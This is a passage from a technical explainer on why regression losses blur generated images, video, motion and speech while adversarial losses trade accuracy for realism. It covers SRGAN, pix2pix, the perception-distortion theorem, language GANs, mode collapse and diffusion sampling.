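Images, video and speech show the same averaging as motion, because a value halfway between two pixel colours or two sound levels is also valid, but text does not, because no word is halfway between "left" and "right". Most of the direct comparisons date from 2015 to 2022, and newer systems have overtaken the ones they tested. The comparisons remain useful because several changed the loss and kept the generator the same, and because people rated the results.

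### Enlarging small photographs

Super-resolution turns a small photograph into a large one. At fourfold enlargement, each input pixel becomes 16, and many different textures shrink to the same small image. The output that minimizes squared error is the mean of those textures, which looks smooth.

Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a network called SRResNet with squared error on 350,000 photographs. They then continued training the same generator with a different loss and called the result SRGAN. Its loss adds a discriminator's score to a comparison of the output with the original in the feature space of VGG, an image-recognition network. Finally, 26 raters scored the images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). These are the results for 100 test photographs:

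| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 | 0.694 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet (squared error) | 27.58 | 0.762 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN (with discriminator) | 25.16 | 0.669 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | ∞ | 1 | 4.46 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared error on a reversed logarithmic scale, so higher is better, and a drop of 3 decibels (dB) means the squared error has doubled. SSIM measures how closely local structure matches the original, and higher is also better. SRResNet scores higher than SRGAN on both measures, but the raters clearly preferred SRGAN. SRGAN's squared error is about 1.75 times SRResNet's, and its PSNR is lower even than that of bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula with no learning.

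SRGAN differs from SRResNet in both parts of its loss, but Ledig and colleagues also tested the parts separately on 14 other photographs. Adding the discriminator while keeping the squared error raised the opinion score from 2.98 to 3.43. Replacing the squared error with the VGG comparison then raised it to 3.72, so the discriminator accounts for more than half of the gain. On a third set of only five photographs, no version was significantly better than the others.

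SRGAN moves away from the average when it enlarges a photograph, but it has no random input, so it always gives the same texture for the same photograph. Raffel argues in a blog post on GANs that one good output may matter more in super-resolution than a correct distribution over all possible outputs. The texture may still be wrong, and Ledig and colleagues warn that methods which invent detail may be unsuitable for medicine or surveillance.

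### Why accuracy and realism conflict

A better accuracy measure than PSNR would not remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli prove this for any task in which the input leaves the answer uncertain. They define two quantities:

- Distortion is the average difference between an output and its original, by any measure that is zero when the two are identical.
- The perceptual index is a divergence between the distribution of all outputs and the distribution of real images. It ignores which output belongs to which original.

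If the divergence is the total variation distance, the index has a simple meaning. An ideal observer who must decide whether an image is real or generated answers correctly with probability ½ + ½ · distance. The theorem concerns the best index that any method can reach with a given distortion:

P(D) = lowest perceptual index among all methods with distortion of at most D

Under Blau and Michaeli's perception-distortion theorem, P(D) never rises as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion only adds methods to choose from. P(D) is also convex if the divergence is convex in the output distribution. To see why, suppose a coin flip for each input decides whether to use an accurate method or a realistic one. The distortion is then the average of the two methods' distortions, and the outputs are an even mixture of theirs. Because the divergence is convex, the mixture's perceptual index is at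 most the average of the two methods' indices.

In the waving example, if −1 and +1 again stand for the two waves, we ignore the scatter within each, and the prompt is "a person waves", then the curve is exactly P(D) = 2 − D for squared errors D between 1 and 2.

| Generator | Squared error | Ideal observer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always both arms halfway | 1 | 100% |
| Half of clips halfway, half real waves | 1.5 | 75% |
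| Real waves with either arm equally often | 2 | 50% |

No generator can do better than this line, because every real wave adds 1 to the squared output and the half-raised pose adds nothing.

A curve that never rises could in principle be zero everywhere, and then there would be no conflict. Another of Blau and Michaeli's theorems shows that if a measure has a single best method, and that method reproduces the real distribution, then some arbitrarily small change to the data breaks the match. In the earlier guessing example, the loss that counts every wrong answer equally gives the right distribution if the hidden value is always −1 or +1. Adding a few zeros to the data breaks the match, because the best guess is still never 0.

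*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes from this result that better distortion measures will not make divergences unnecessary, because any such measure will cause artefacts on some data unless the compression is lossless. However, Blau and Michaeli found the conflict milder for measures that capture the content of an image.

Sampling from the true conditional distribution doubles the minimum squared error, so perfect realism never requires losing more than 3 dB of PSNR. SRGAN's PSNR is 2.4 dB lower than SRResNet's, a loss of similar size, although neither network reaches the theoretical optimum.

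Adding a discriminator to a distortion loss is a practical way to move along this curve, because the discriminator's weight sets the balance between accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli trained a Wasserstein GAN to remove noise from images of digits and varied this weight. As it increased, the outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of these denoisers had the same squared error as a method that always picks the most probable image, but its outputs were far more realistic.

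They also compared 16 super-resolution methods using six accuracy measures. By any of the six, no method had both very high accuracy and very high realism. Close to that limit, more realistic methods were less accurate, but methods far from it could improve on both. So if adding a discriminator improves both scores, that doesn't contradict the theorem, because the original model may have been far from the limit.

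*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended this line of research to compression by adding a realism constraint to Shannon's classical formula for the least distortion at a given number of bits. The constraint creates a tradeoff among file size, accuracy and realism.

### Translating one picture into another

In image translation, a network turns one kind of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), Isola, Zhu and colleagues trained one such network, pix2pix, with absolute error (L1), a discriminator, or both. Their discriminator receives both the input and the output, so it can also reject a realistic picture that does not fit the input.

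| Task | Measure | L1 only | L1 and discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to street photo | Pixels a recognition network labels correctly | 42% | 66% |
| Map to aerial photo | Raters fooled | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Aerial photo to map | Raters fooled | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Street photo to labels | Pixels labelled correctly | 86% | 83% |

The discriminator helped most when the input left much of the output undetermined, as in generating an aerial photograph from a map, which does not specify the trees and roofs. Generating a map from an aerial photograph leaves few choices because the output is a simple drawing, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In labelling street photos, where each pixel has nearly one right answer, the discriminator made the results slightly worse. The network trained with a discriminator alone labelled only 74% of the pixels correctly and added small objects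 that were not in the photo.

The averaging also affected colour. Under L1, the best value for an uncertain pixel is the median of the plausible colours, which tends to be greyish, so a bus came out grey. A discriminator that judged single pixels was enough to turn the bus red, but it didn't make the image sharper. One that judged patches of 16 by 16 pixels made the images sharp but left repeating tiles. Patches of 70 by 70 pixels reduced the tiling and scored best, while a discriminator that judged the whole image scored much lower, perhaps because it was harder to train. The errors a discriminator can correct therefore depend on how much of the output it judges at once, as with the discriminator that scored each arm separately.

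In another test, pix2pix coloured black-and-white photographs and fooled raters in 22.5% of trials. An earlier network trained with squared error fooled them in 16.3%, but the difference was not significant. A third network, designed for this task, fooled them in 27.8%. It treated colouring as a choice among colour classes, so it could assign probability to several colours and avoid the grey average without a discriminator.

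Isola and colleagues also gave the generator random noise, but it learned to ignore the noise. Like SRGAN, their final system produces roughly one output per input, with only slight variation. The discriminator removed the blur but did not make the generator produce the range of possible outputs.

### Predicting the next frames of a video

A video has many possible continuations, and their number grows with time. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) illustrates the problem with a case in which two continuations are equally likely. Training with squared error leads the model to predict their average, but a discriminator that receives the earlier frames along with the prediction can easily recognise that average as fake.

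Their network predicted one frame from the previous four. They trained it on sports videos and tested it on 378 clips from another collection, measuring only the moving parts of the image.

| Prediction | PSNR (dB) | Sharpness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 24.7 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| Squared error and discriminator | 30.6 | 25.2 |
| Copy of the last frame | 28.6 | 24.6 |
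| Pixels moved along their previous paths | 31.6 | 25.3 |

The discriminator improved both sharpness and accuracy. But the network trained with it also received extra training on larger image patches, unlike the two networks above it in the table. The same extra training raised PSNR from 29.4 to 29.9 for another loss, which compares the edges in the two images, so it probably explains part of the discriminator's gain.

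Here the network trained on squared error had the lowest PSNR of the trained networks, and it scored below a copy of the last frame. Squared-error training should give the best PSNR, since PSNR is a rescaled squared error, so this network was far from the best possible predictor and averaging alone cannot explain its result. Training on one collection and testing on another may have contributed. In a harder test with eight predicted frames, the discriminator did not improve on absolute error, with a PSNR of 21.1 against 21.3 for the first frame.

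Like pix2pix, this network does not benefit from noise. Mathieu and colleagues trained it with and without a random input and saw no difference. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by combining a discriminator with a VAE. The generator has to rebuild the real continuation from the encoder's code, so it learns to use the code. During this training, however, the generator never receives a purely random code, as it does when making new videos. Lee and colleagues therefore used one discriminator for videos from encoded codes and another for videos from random codes.

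They compared this combination with the VAE alone and the GAN alone. On one dataset, which shows a robot arm moving at random and pushing objects, each model predicted ten frames from two. For each model, 25 people made 1,000 judgements about which of two videos was real.

- The GAN alone fooled people most often, but its videos were much less varied.
- The VAE alone gave varied videos but fooled people least often of the three.
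- The combination was nearly as varied as the VAE and fooled people at a rate roughly halfway between the other two.

Averaging 100 predictions from the same start shows how much they vary. If the arm moves differently each time, it fades from the averaged picture, as it did for the VAE and for the combined VAE and GAN. With the GAN alone, the arm stayed visible because the predictions were so alike. Blur in the averaged picture is therefore a sign of variety, unlike blur within a single prediction, which is a fault.

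The other dataset shows people walking, running, boxing, clapping and waving. In one hand-waving clip, the VAE's small limbs disappeared in later frames, while the combined model preserved them. The combined model also fooled people most often on this dataset, clearly more often than the GAN alone. After ten frames of context, little uncertainty remained about what came next, and even a network that makes one prediction per input gave reasonable results.

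PSNR was again misleading on the robot videos, where an earlier VAE trained with squared error scored highest of the methods compared, although its videos were blurry and unrealistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that simply adding likelihood and adversarial objectives together works poorly, but Lee and colleagues' result is a counterexample, at least for a VAE with a separate discriminator for each kind of code.

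### Over-smoothed speech

Many speech synthesisers first produce a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment. A second network, the vocoder, turns the grid into sound. A sentence can be spoken with many different pitches, rhythms and stresses, so it has many correct spectrograms. Predicted spectrograms can lose fine detail, especially at high frequencies, which researchers call over-smoothing.

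In *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022) examined recordings and found that, for the same speech sound, the distribution of loudness at a given frequency often has several separate peaks. They then compared remedies for over-smoothness on the same baseline, FastSpeech, which predicts all parts of the spectrogram at once and learns from absolute error. Listeners scored the synthetic speech from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured sharpness as the variation in an edge filter's response to the spectrogram.

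| Method | Opinion score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3.64 | 0.072 |
| Absolute error, with pitch, duration and energy as inputs | 3.83 | 0.184 |
| Mixture of several Laplace distributions | 3.72 | 0.296 |
| GAN | 3.76 | 0.326 |
| Glow, a normalising flow | 3.78 | 0.310 |
| Real spectrogram through the same vocoder | 3.90 | 0.367 |

Four of the five trained models learn by likelihood, since minimizing absolute error is the same as maximizing likelihood under a single Laplace distribution. The mixture and the flow can represent several peaks, so they restored most of the missing sharpness without a discriminator. This is strong evidence that the smoothing comes from limiting the output distribution to one peak, not from likelihood training itself.

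The extra inputs instead reduced the number of correct answers per input without changing the loss, much as "waves with the left arm" allows fewer motions than "waves". They gave the highest opinion score of the trained models but only half the sharpness of a real spectrogram, so listeners do not judge by sharpness alone. The opinion scores have margins of about ±0.1, so the best methods plausibly improve on absolute error, but the ranking among the remedies is uncertain.

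The flow's advantage depended on its capacity. It needed about twice as many parameters as the baseline, and on recordings of many speakers it scored 2.94, no better than the 2.96 for absolute error. The GAN scored 3.14. With pitch, duration and energy as inputs, the two reached 3.30 and 3.35. The margins are wider here, but the pattern is consistent with the flow being too small for the more varied data.

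*Arabic TTS with FastPitch* (2025) studies over-smoothing in speech synthesis along with adversarial training, and proposes a way to measure it. The method treats each moment of the spectrogram as a curve over the frequency bands and splits that curve into slow and fast ripples. Smoothing reduces the energy in the fast ripples. This resembles the earlier walking calculation, in which averaging two walkers removed fast movements sooner than the main swing.

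### Why text does not blur

A language model gives every word, or piece of a word, a probability and then draws one. If half the training sentences continue "she waved with her" with "left" and half with "right", the best model under likelihood gives each word half the probability, and every sample contains one of them. A network that instead predicted a word's numerical code by squared error could produce a value between the codes for the two words.

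Likelihood training has a different weakness in text. If the model gives unsuitable words a total probability of 1% at every step, its log-likelihood falls by only 0.01 nats per word. A 20-word sentence then has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsuitable word, and the model has to continue from the mistake. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) shows samples of this kind from a likelihood-trained model that are grammatical but make little overall sense.

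A simple remedy is to lower the sampling temperature α, which raises each probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one unsuitable word has a probability of 1% and two good words share the other 99% in a ratio of 60 to 40. At α = 0.5, the unsuitable word drops to about 0.02%, and the ratio between the good words becomes 69 to 31. As α approaches 0, the model always produces the same sentence. Lowering the temperature therefore improves quality but reduces variety, and it requires no further training.

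GANs seemed promising for text because they train the generator on its own output, whereas likelihood training only teaches a model to continue real sentences. But words are discrete, so the generator cannot use the discriminator's gradient to adjust a word slightly. Most language GANs instead use reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward, which gives a much noisier training signal.

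Early papers reported that GANs produced better sentences than likelihood training did. One common test used sentences from a fixed network, so researchers could compute the probability of each generated sentence under that network. The scores below are negative log-probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, normal temperature | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
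| Best GAN in the comparison (IRL) | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature was enough to beat every GAN in the table. But the test ignores variety, and the model with the best score produces almost the same sentence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. On news sentences, the likelihood-trained model beat the GANs on quality at every level of variety. On synthetic sentences, an alternative method called cooperative training matched it. They tried 300 settings for their own GAN, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model. They attribute the GANs' poor results mainly to the difficulty of training on discrete words.

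*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between GANs and likelihood-trained language models, using a GAN without likelihood pretraining. The GAN scored slightly better on one measure that combines quality and variety, but another comparison suggested that the likelihood-trained model's samples were more varied. The GAN's sentences were slightly more consistent overall but less consistent between neighbouring words.

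These experiments used small models by current standards, and they don't rule out adversarial methods for text. Large language models still begin with likelihood training on text, usually followed by reinforcement learning. The comparison with text applies to motion generators that choose among movement tokens.

### Where current image generators use a discriminator

Many current image generators are latent diffusion models, which combine both kinds of training. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. A diffusion model learns to generate latents, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them back into images. A later section explains why the diffusion model's squared-error training does not blur its samples.

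The decoder faces the same problem as super-resolution, because several images can have nearly the same latent. If it were trained with squared or absolute error alone, it would average their fine details. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) therefore trains the autoencoder with a loss that compares images in a network's feature space and, as in pix2pix, a discriminator that classifies patches as real or generated. The discriminator only has to correct local detail, because the latent already determines the rest of the image.

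Training the two parts separately can still lose some detail, because the diffusion model's loss does not depend on how the decoder will use the latent. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) adds a loss that compares the decoder's internal features, without an additional discriminator. This improved FID by 6% to 20% on three datasets and made the images sharper.

Speech synthesis can divide the work in a similar way. The vocoder in Ren and colleagues' comparison, Parallel WaveGAN, is a GAN, so even their over-smoothed baseline used adversarial training for its last step. That vocoder could not restore detail missing from the spectrogram. Motion generators that first produce a compressed code face the same risk. If the code doesn't determine a detail of the movement, a decoder trained only with squared error will average that detail, even when the code specifies which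 arm moves.

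## What does adversarial training leave out?

Adversarial training can drop a whole mode, such as left-arm waves, and it more often loses finer variation within each mode.

### Why a collapsed generator can persist

If a generator makes only right-arm waves, an ideal discriminator gives it no direction towards left-arm ones, as calculated earlier. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes how this problem persists with real networks. The generator rarely produces samples near a missing mode, so it gets few chances to improve there, while the discriminator often gives high scores to samples near modes the generator already covers.

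If one clip in 1,000 is a left-arm wave and each update uses 64 clips, 94% of updates contain no left-arm wave. When one appears, it already lies where the discriminator's score is high and nearly flat, so the update hardly changes how many noise vectors produce left-arm waves.

Models without a discriminator can collapse for the same reason. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) studies normalising flows that generate states of a physical system. Training usually minimises the reverse KL on the flow's own samples, so once the flow has dropped a mode, training no longer includes samples from it. Likelihood training uses samples from the target distribution, which include every mode.

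Updating the generator and discriminator in turn can also keep the generator collapsed. Salimans and colleagues explained that all its samples can move together to the point the discriminator scores highest, then move elsewhere once the discriminator lowers its score there. For example, the generator might produce only right-arm waves, then only left-arm waves, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

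*Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reproduces the cycle with data in eight tight clusters on a circle, replacing the generator network with a set of movable points. In some settings the points quickly spread over all eight clusters. In others they stay together and jump from cluster to cluster without end.

The size of the discriminator matters too. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that training may appear successful while the generator's distribution is still far from the data. This can happen because the average of any fixed scoring function with values between 0 and 1 over 10,000 randomly chosen real clips is typically within 0.005 of its average over the full distribution of real clips. A generator that produced only those 10,000 clips would therefore get almost the same average score as the real data.

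The more functions a discriminator can compute, the more clips the generator needs to match all their averages. According to *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017), about n log n/ε² outputs are enough to bring the objective within ε of its optimum, where n is the size of the discriminator. This explains a shortage of distinct waves better than the absence of left-arm waves, since even a small discriminator can learn to recognise left-arm waves.

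### Counting distinct outputs

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, used a program to pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any were near-duplicates.

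Researchers trained GANs on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a standard model, a batch of 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, so they estimated that the model could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. The exact birthday formula gives about 115,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which gives about 89,000. Another GAN, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce a duplicate half the time, which suggests up to a million distinct faces.

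The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced much less variety in some classes than in others. For cars and frogs, a batch of 50 images was enough to find a duplicate, which suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 distinct images of each. Aeroplanes and ships needed batches of 500.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This roughly matches the theory, though Arora and Zhang call it a crude first test.

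A generator that makes a million different right-arm waves easily passes the birthday test, even if it never uses the left arm. The test also needs sharp images. When Arora and Zhang tried it on a VAE, the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same, so the test could not show whether likelihood training gives more variety.

### Comparing how often each kind of image occurs

Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, tested whether generators produce each kind of image in the right proportion. They grouped the training images into clusters by pixel similarity and assigned each of 20,000 generated images to its nearest cluster. They then counted the clusters whose share of the generated images differed significantly from their share of the training images. At a 5% significance level, a perfect generator should differ in about 5% of clusters by chance.

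One study compared GANs and VAEs with a much simpler model, a mixture of Gaussians trained by likelihood. Each of its components is an average face plus ten directions in which that face can vary. The table shows results for 200 clusters of celebrity faces. A higher sharpness score means a larger share of fine detail.

| Images | Clusters with the wrong share | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 7% | −3.4 (all real photographs) |
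| Gaussian mixture, likelihood | 12% | −5.4 |
| Gaussian mixture, adversarial | 30% | −3.8 |
| Gaussian mixture, sharpened by a GAN | 34% | −3.5 |
| WGAN-GP (a Wasserstein GAN) | 32% | −3.9 |
| DCGAN | 69% | not reported |
| VAE | 73% | not reported |
| BEGAN (another GAN) | 85% | not reported |

The two mixtures give the most informative comparison because they are the same kind of model trained differently. Adversarial training made the faces almost as sharp as real ones, but it left many more clusters with the wrong share of faces and gave the data a far lower likelihood. The adversarial mixture's noise terms also shrank early in training until they had practically no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarial mixture had 500 components and the likelihood-trained one had 1,000.

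Richardson and Weiss trained a pix2pix network to add detail to the faces generated by the mixture model. The mixture model still determined each face's overall structure, but the share of clusters that appeared in the wrong proportions rose from 12% to 34%.

The VAE's poor result contradicts the idea that likelihood training always covers the data. However, the result may be partly due to the test, because the clusters depend on pixel values and blurring a face could move it into a different cluster.

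The test might also favour the mixture, because Richardson and Weiss used k-means clustering both in the test and to initialise the mixture. When they changed the initialisation, the mixture did slightly worse but still beat most of the GANs.

### What image GANs omit

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) identified missing content by using a network to label each pixel as one of 336 types of object. They then compared how much area each type covers in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. Progressive GAN, an image generator, produced too few people, cars and fences when trained on photographs of churches. When trained on bedrooms, it left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture.

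To see how the omissions happen, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing these objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce from any input. If those layers cannot produce an image, neither can the whole generator. In the closest images, the generator left the missing objects out entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. For example, it would reproduce a church without the person standing in front of it.

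Newer GANs left out less. The distance between the object statistics of real and generated bedrooms was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for its successor, StyleGAN. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

### Precision and recall

Researchers now usually measure realism and coverage separately. Precision measures realism as the share of generated samples that fall within the range of the real data, and recall measures coverage as the share of real samples that fall within the range of the generator.

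In the waving example, real waves again lie around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. Suppose a clip is within a distribution's range if it lies within three standard deviations of one of the distribution's centres.

| Generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average, with a scatter of 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Broad Gaussian | 29% | 100% |
| Only right-arm waves | 100% | 50% |
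| Both waves, but with a scatter of 0.01 | 100% | 24% |
| 90% right-arm waves | 100% | 100% |
| Both waves equally often | 100% | 100% |

An averaging generator has zero precision and zero recall, because it produces no realistic waves and covers none of the real ones. The broad Gaussian has low precision but full recall. The generator with two narrow clusters has lower recall than the one that uses only the right arm, because the narrow clusters miss most of the variation within each wave.

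These definitions ignore proportions, so a generator that uses the right arm 90% of the time gets full marks. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, define the scores differently. They split the data distribution P and the model's distribution Q into a shared part μ and a remainder:

P = β · μ + (1 − β) · (data that the model misses)

Q = α · μ + (1 − α) · (samples that the data lack)

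Here α is the precision and β is the recall. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, which form a curve. For the generator with 90% right-arm waves, the curve includes 100% precision with 56% recall, 60% precision with 60% recall, and 20% precision with 100% recall.

Sajjadi and colleagues found that GANs tend to have high precision and low recall, and VAEs the reverse. They also showed that models that differ in this way can have similar FIDs. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits had FIDs of 32 and 29, but one made realistic images of only some digits while the other made poor images of all ten.

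*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) returned to the simpler definitions and estimated them with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. The method converts each image into the internal features of a recognition network and draws a sphere around it that reaches its third-nearest neighbour. The spheres around the real images together form the range of the data, and those around the generated images form the range of the generator.

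They checked the scores with truncation, which shifts a GAN's input towards its average value. Truncation makes faces more realistic but more alike, and precision rose while recall fell, reaching zero at full truncation, when every input is the same. By contrast, the method of Sajjadi and colleagues gave the lowest precision to a heavily truncated generator with excellent images. Averaging a GAN's inputs produces a realistic face, whereas averaging the pixels of many faces produces a blur.

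### How far the remedies restore coverage

Many GANs give the discriminator a statistic that measures how much the images in a batch vary. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that removing this statistic from StyleGAN raised precision and lowered recall. Weakening the penalty on the discriminator's slope by a factor of 100 shifted the balance further towards precision.

A slope penalty can help coverage because it works approximately like adding noise to the discriminator's input images. In the waving example, if a generator makes only right-arm waves, the slope of log D at the centre of those waves shows how strongly an ideal discriminator pulls it towards the left. That slope is practically zero with the natural scatter of 0.1, 0.002 if noise raises the total standard deviation to 0.5, and 0.15 if noise raises it to 1. The noise therefore has to be about half as large as the distance between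 the two waves before the pull becomes noticeable.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) addresses the cycling between modes. It computes the generator's update as if the discriminator had already responded with several updates, so the generator gains less by moving every sample to the point the discriminator currently scores highest. Coverage improved as the number of anticipated updates increased.

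The earlier tests of packing and relativistic losses used images made of three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Counting the combinations that appear at least once can be misleading, because some may be very rare. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the reverse KL between the generated frequencies and equal frequencies. The last column converts it into an effective number, 1,000 · e^(−KL), the number of equally frequent combinations that would have the same variety.

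| Generator | Combinations found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 33 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 482 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 657 |
| Small network, ordinary loss | 693 | 396 |
| Small network, relativistic loss | 1,000 | 925 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 971 |

The rows for the two small networks come from the earlier comparison of losses. The relativistic loss raised their effective numbers more than their counts. R3GAN combines this loss with a more modern network. By comparison, adding a batch statistic to a small Progressive GAN raised the number of combinations only from 857 to 881.

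The test is easy for a large enough network, though. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* reports that reasonably sized GANs found all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The test also doesn't measure variety within a combination, such as different ways of writing the same digits.

On photographs, R3GAN had better recall than older GANs and about the same as diffusion models or slightly less:

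- On faces at 256 pixels, its recall was 0.49, against 0.43 for StyleGAN2.
- On ImageNet at 64 pixels, it was 0.59, against 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models.
- On CIFAR-10, it was 0.57, against 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, which nevertheless has the better FID.

These figures suggest that modern adversarial training can recover most of the lost coverage. But Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text, where the range of possible outputs is much greater.

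### Do likelihood-trained models cover their data?

Li and Malik argue that likelihood training guarantees full recall, because the penalty for giving a recording zero probability is infinite. If so, better samples from a likelihood-trained model would mean a better model, whereas a GAN can improve its samples by dropping difficult modes.

However, forward KL penalizes a model less for underproducing a motion that is rare in the data. If a model makes left-arm waves 1% of the time instead of 50%, its forward KL is 1.61 nats, the same as for the broad Gaussian. If a gesture makes up one clip in 1,000 and the model produces it a tenth as often, the forward KL is 0.0014 nats. A model could underproduce many rare gestures with little increase in forward KL.

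Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested whether language models show this kind of shortfall. They used three model families whose training text is public, which let them compare the models' continuations with the real ones after the same opening words. Each opening usually has only one recorded continuation, so they could not measure variety separately for each opening. Instead, they used the similarity between texts to measure the variety of openings and continuations together, then subtracted the variety of the openings alone.

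The table gives their results as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, for openings of three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) and continuations of two to four tokens.

| Source of the continuation | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Drawn from the model's own probabilities | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| The same, without the least likely tokens | 287 | 232 | 230 |
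| Always the most likely token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Sampling from the model's own probabilities is the fairest test of training, because the other two methods deliberately reduce variety. Sampled this way, the models' output had 8% to 12% less variety than their training text. The gap persisted in larger models with up to 7 billion parameters and in continuations of up to 64 tokens.

For OLMo, the gap for 16-token continuations shrank from 5% after an 8-token opening to 1.5% after a 32-token opening, presumably because a longer opening leaves fewer plausible continuations.

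This is the opposite of the broad Gaussian's error, which is too much variety. Underproducing rare continuations could explain part of the gap, but Wu and Farnia did not isolate the cause. Models can also drift away from real text as they continue their own, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, since the gap already appears within two to four tokens.

Raising the sampling temperature can restore the total amount of variety, but Wu and Farnia found that this alone is not enough. In a separate test, they generated ten continuations per opening and gave more weight to the underrepresented ones. This raised OLMo's effective number from 366 to 377, so the model was already producing some of the missing variety, but too rarely.

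Image generators had a larger gap. For 20,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection, the effective number was 40.5 for real photographs and 30.3 for images from SDXL, a latent diffusion model. SDXL's training data came from a different and much larger collection, so this comparison does not directly measure what training lost. On ImageNet, Wu and Farnia tested three diffusion models and one GAN, and all four produced images that varied less than real images of the same class.

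## Why do diffusion models not blur, although they are trained by regression?

A diffusion model's network predicts averages, and its first prediction from pure noise is the half-raised wave. But the sampler takes only a small step towards that prediction, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. After a few steps, the noisy motion resembles one wave more than the other, so the average of the motions compatible with it is a proper one-armed wave.

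### From an average to one wave

Training mixes a recording x with Gaussian noise z,

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · z

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives x_t and t, and learns to recover x by squared error. (Many networks predict z − x instead, which amounts to the same thing.) Bishop's result applies at every noise level, so the best prediction is the average of all recordings that fit x_t. If the waves lie exactly at −1 and +1 and are equally frequent, that average is

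best prediction = tanh( (1 − t) · x_t / t² )

At t = 1 it is 0 for every noise vector. To move from noise level t to t − h, the sampler mixes the current sample with the prediction:

x_(t−h) = (1 − h/t) · x_t + (h/t) · prediction

The table follows a sample that starts from the noise value 0.5, with infinitely small steps.

| Noise level t | Sample | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
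| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Near the midpoint, 0, the prediction is (1 − t)/t² times the sample. Above t ≈ 0.62 this factor is below 1, and the sample shrinks towards the average. Below t ≈ 0.62 the factor exceeds 1 and any small displacement from 0 grows, so the midpoint becomes unstable, as it is under a discriminator. Every positive noise value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, which gives both waves their correct share.

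The noisy sample therefore works like a prompt that becomes more specific at each step. "A person waves" becomes something like "a person waves with the right arm", and the average of the motions that fit this description is a realistic motion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes the same progression as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail.

### How the regression loss bounds the likelihood

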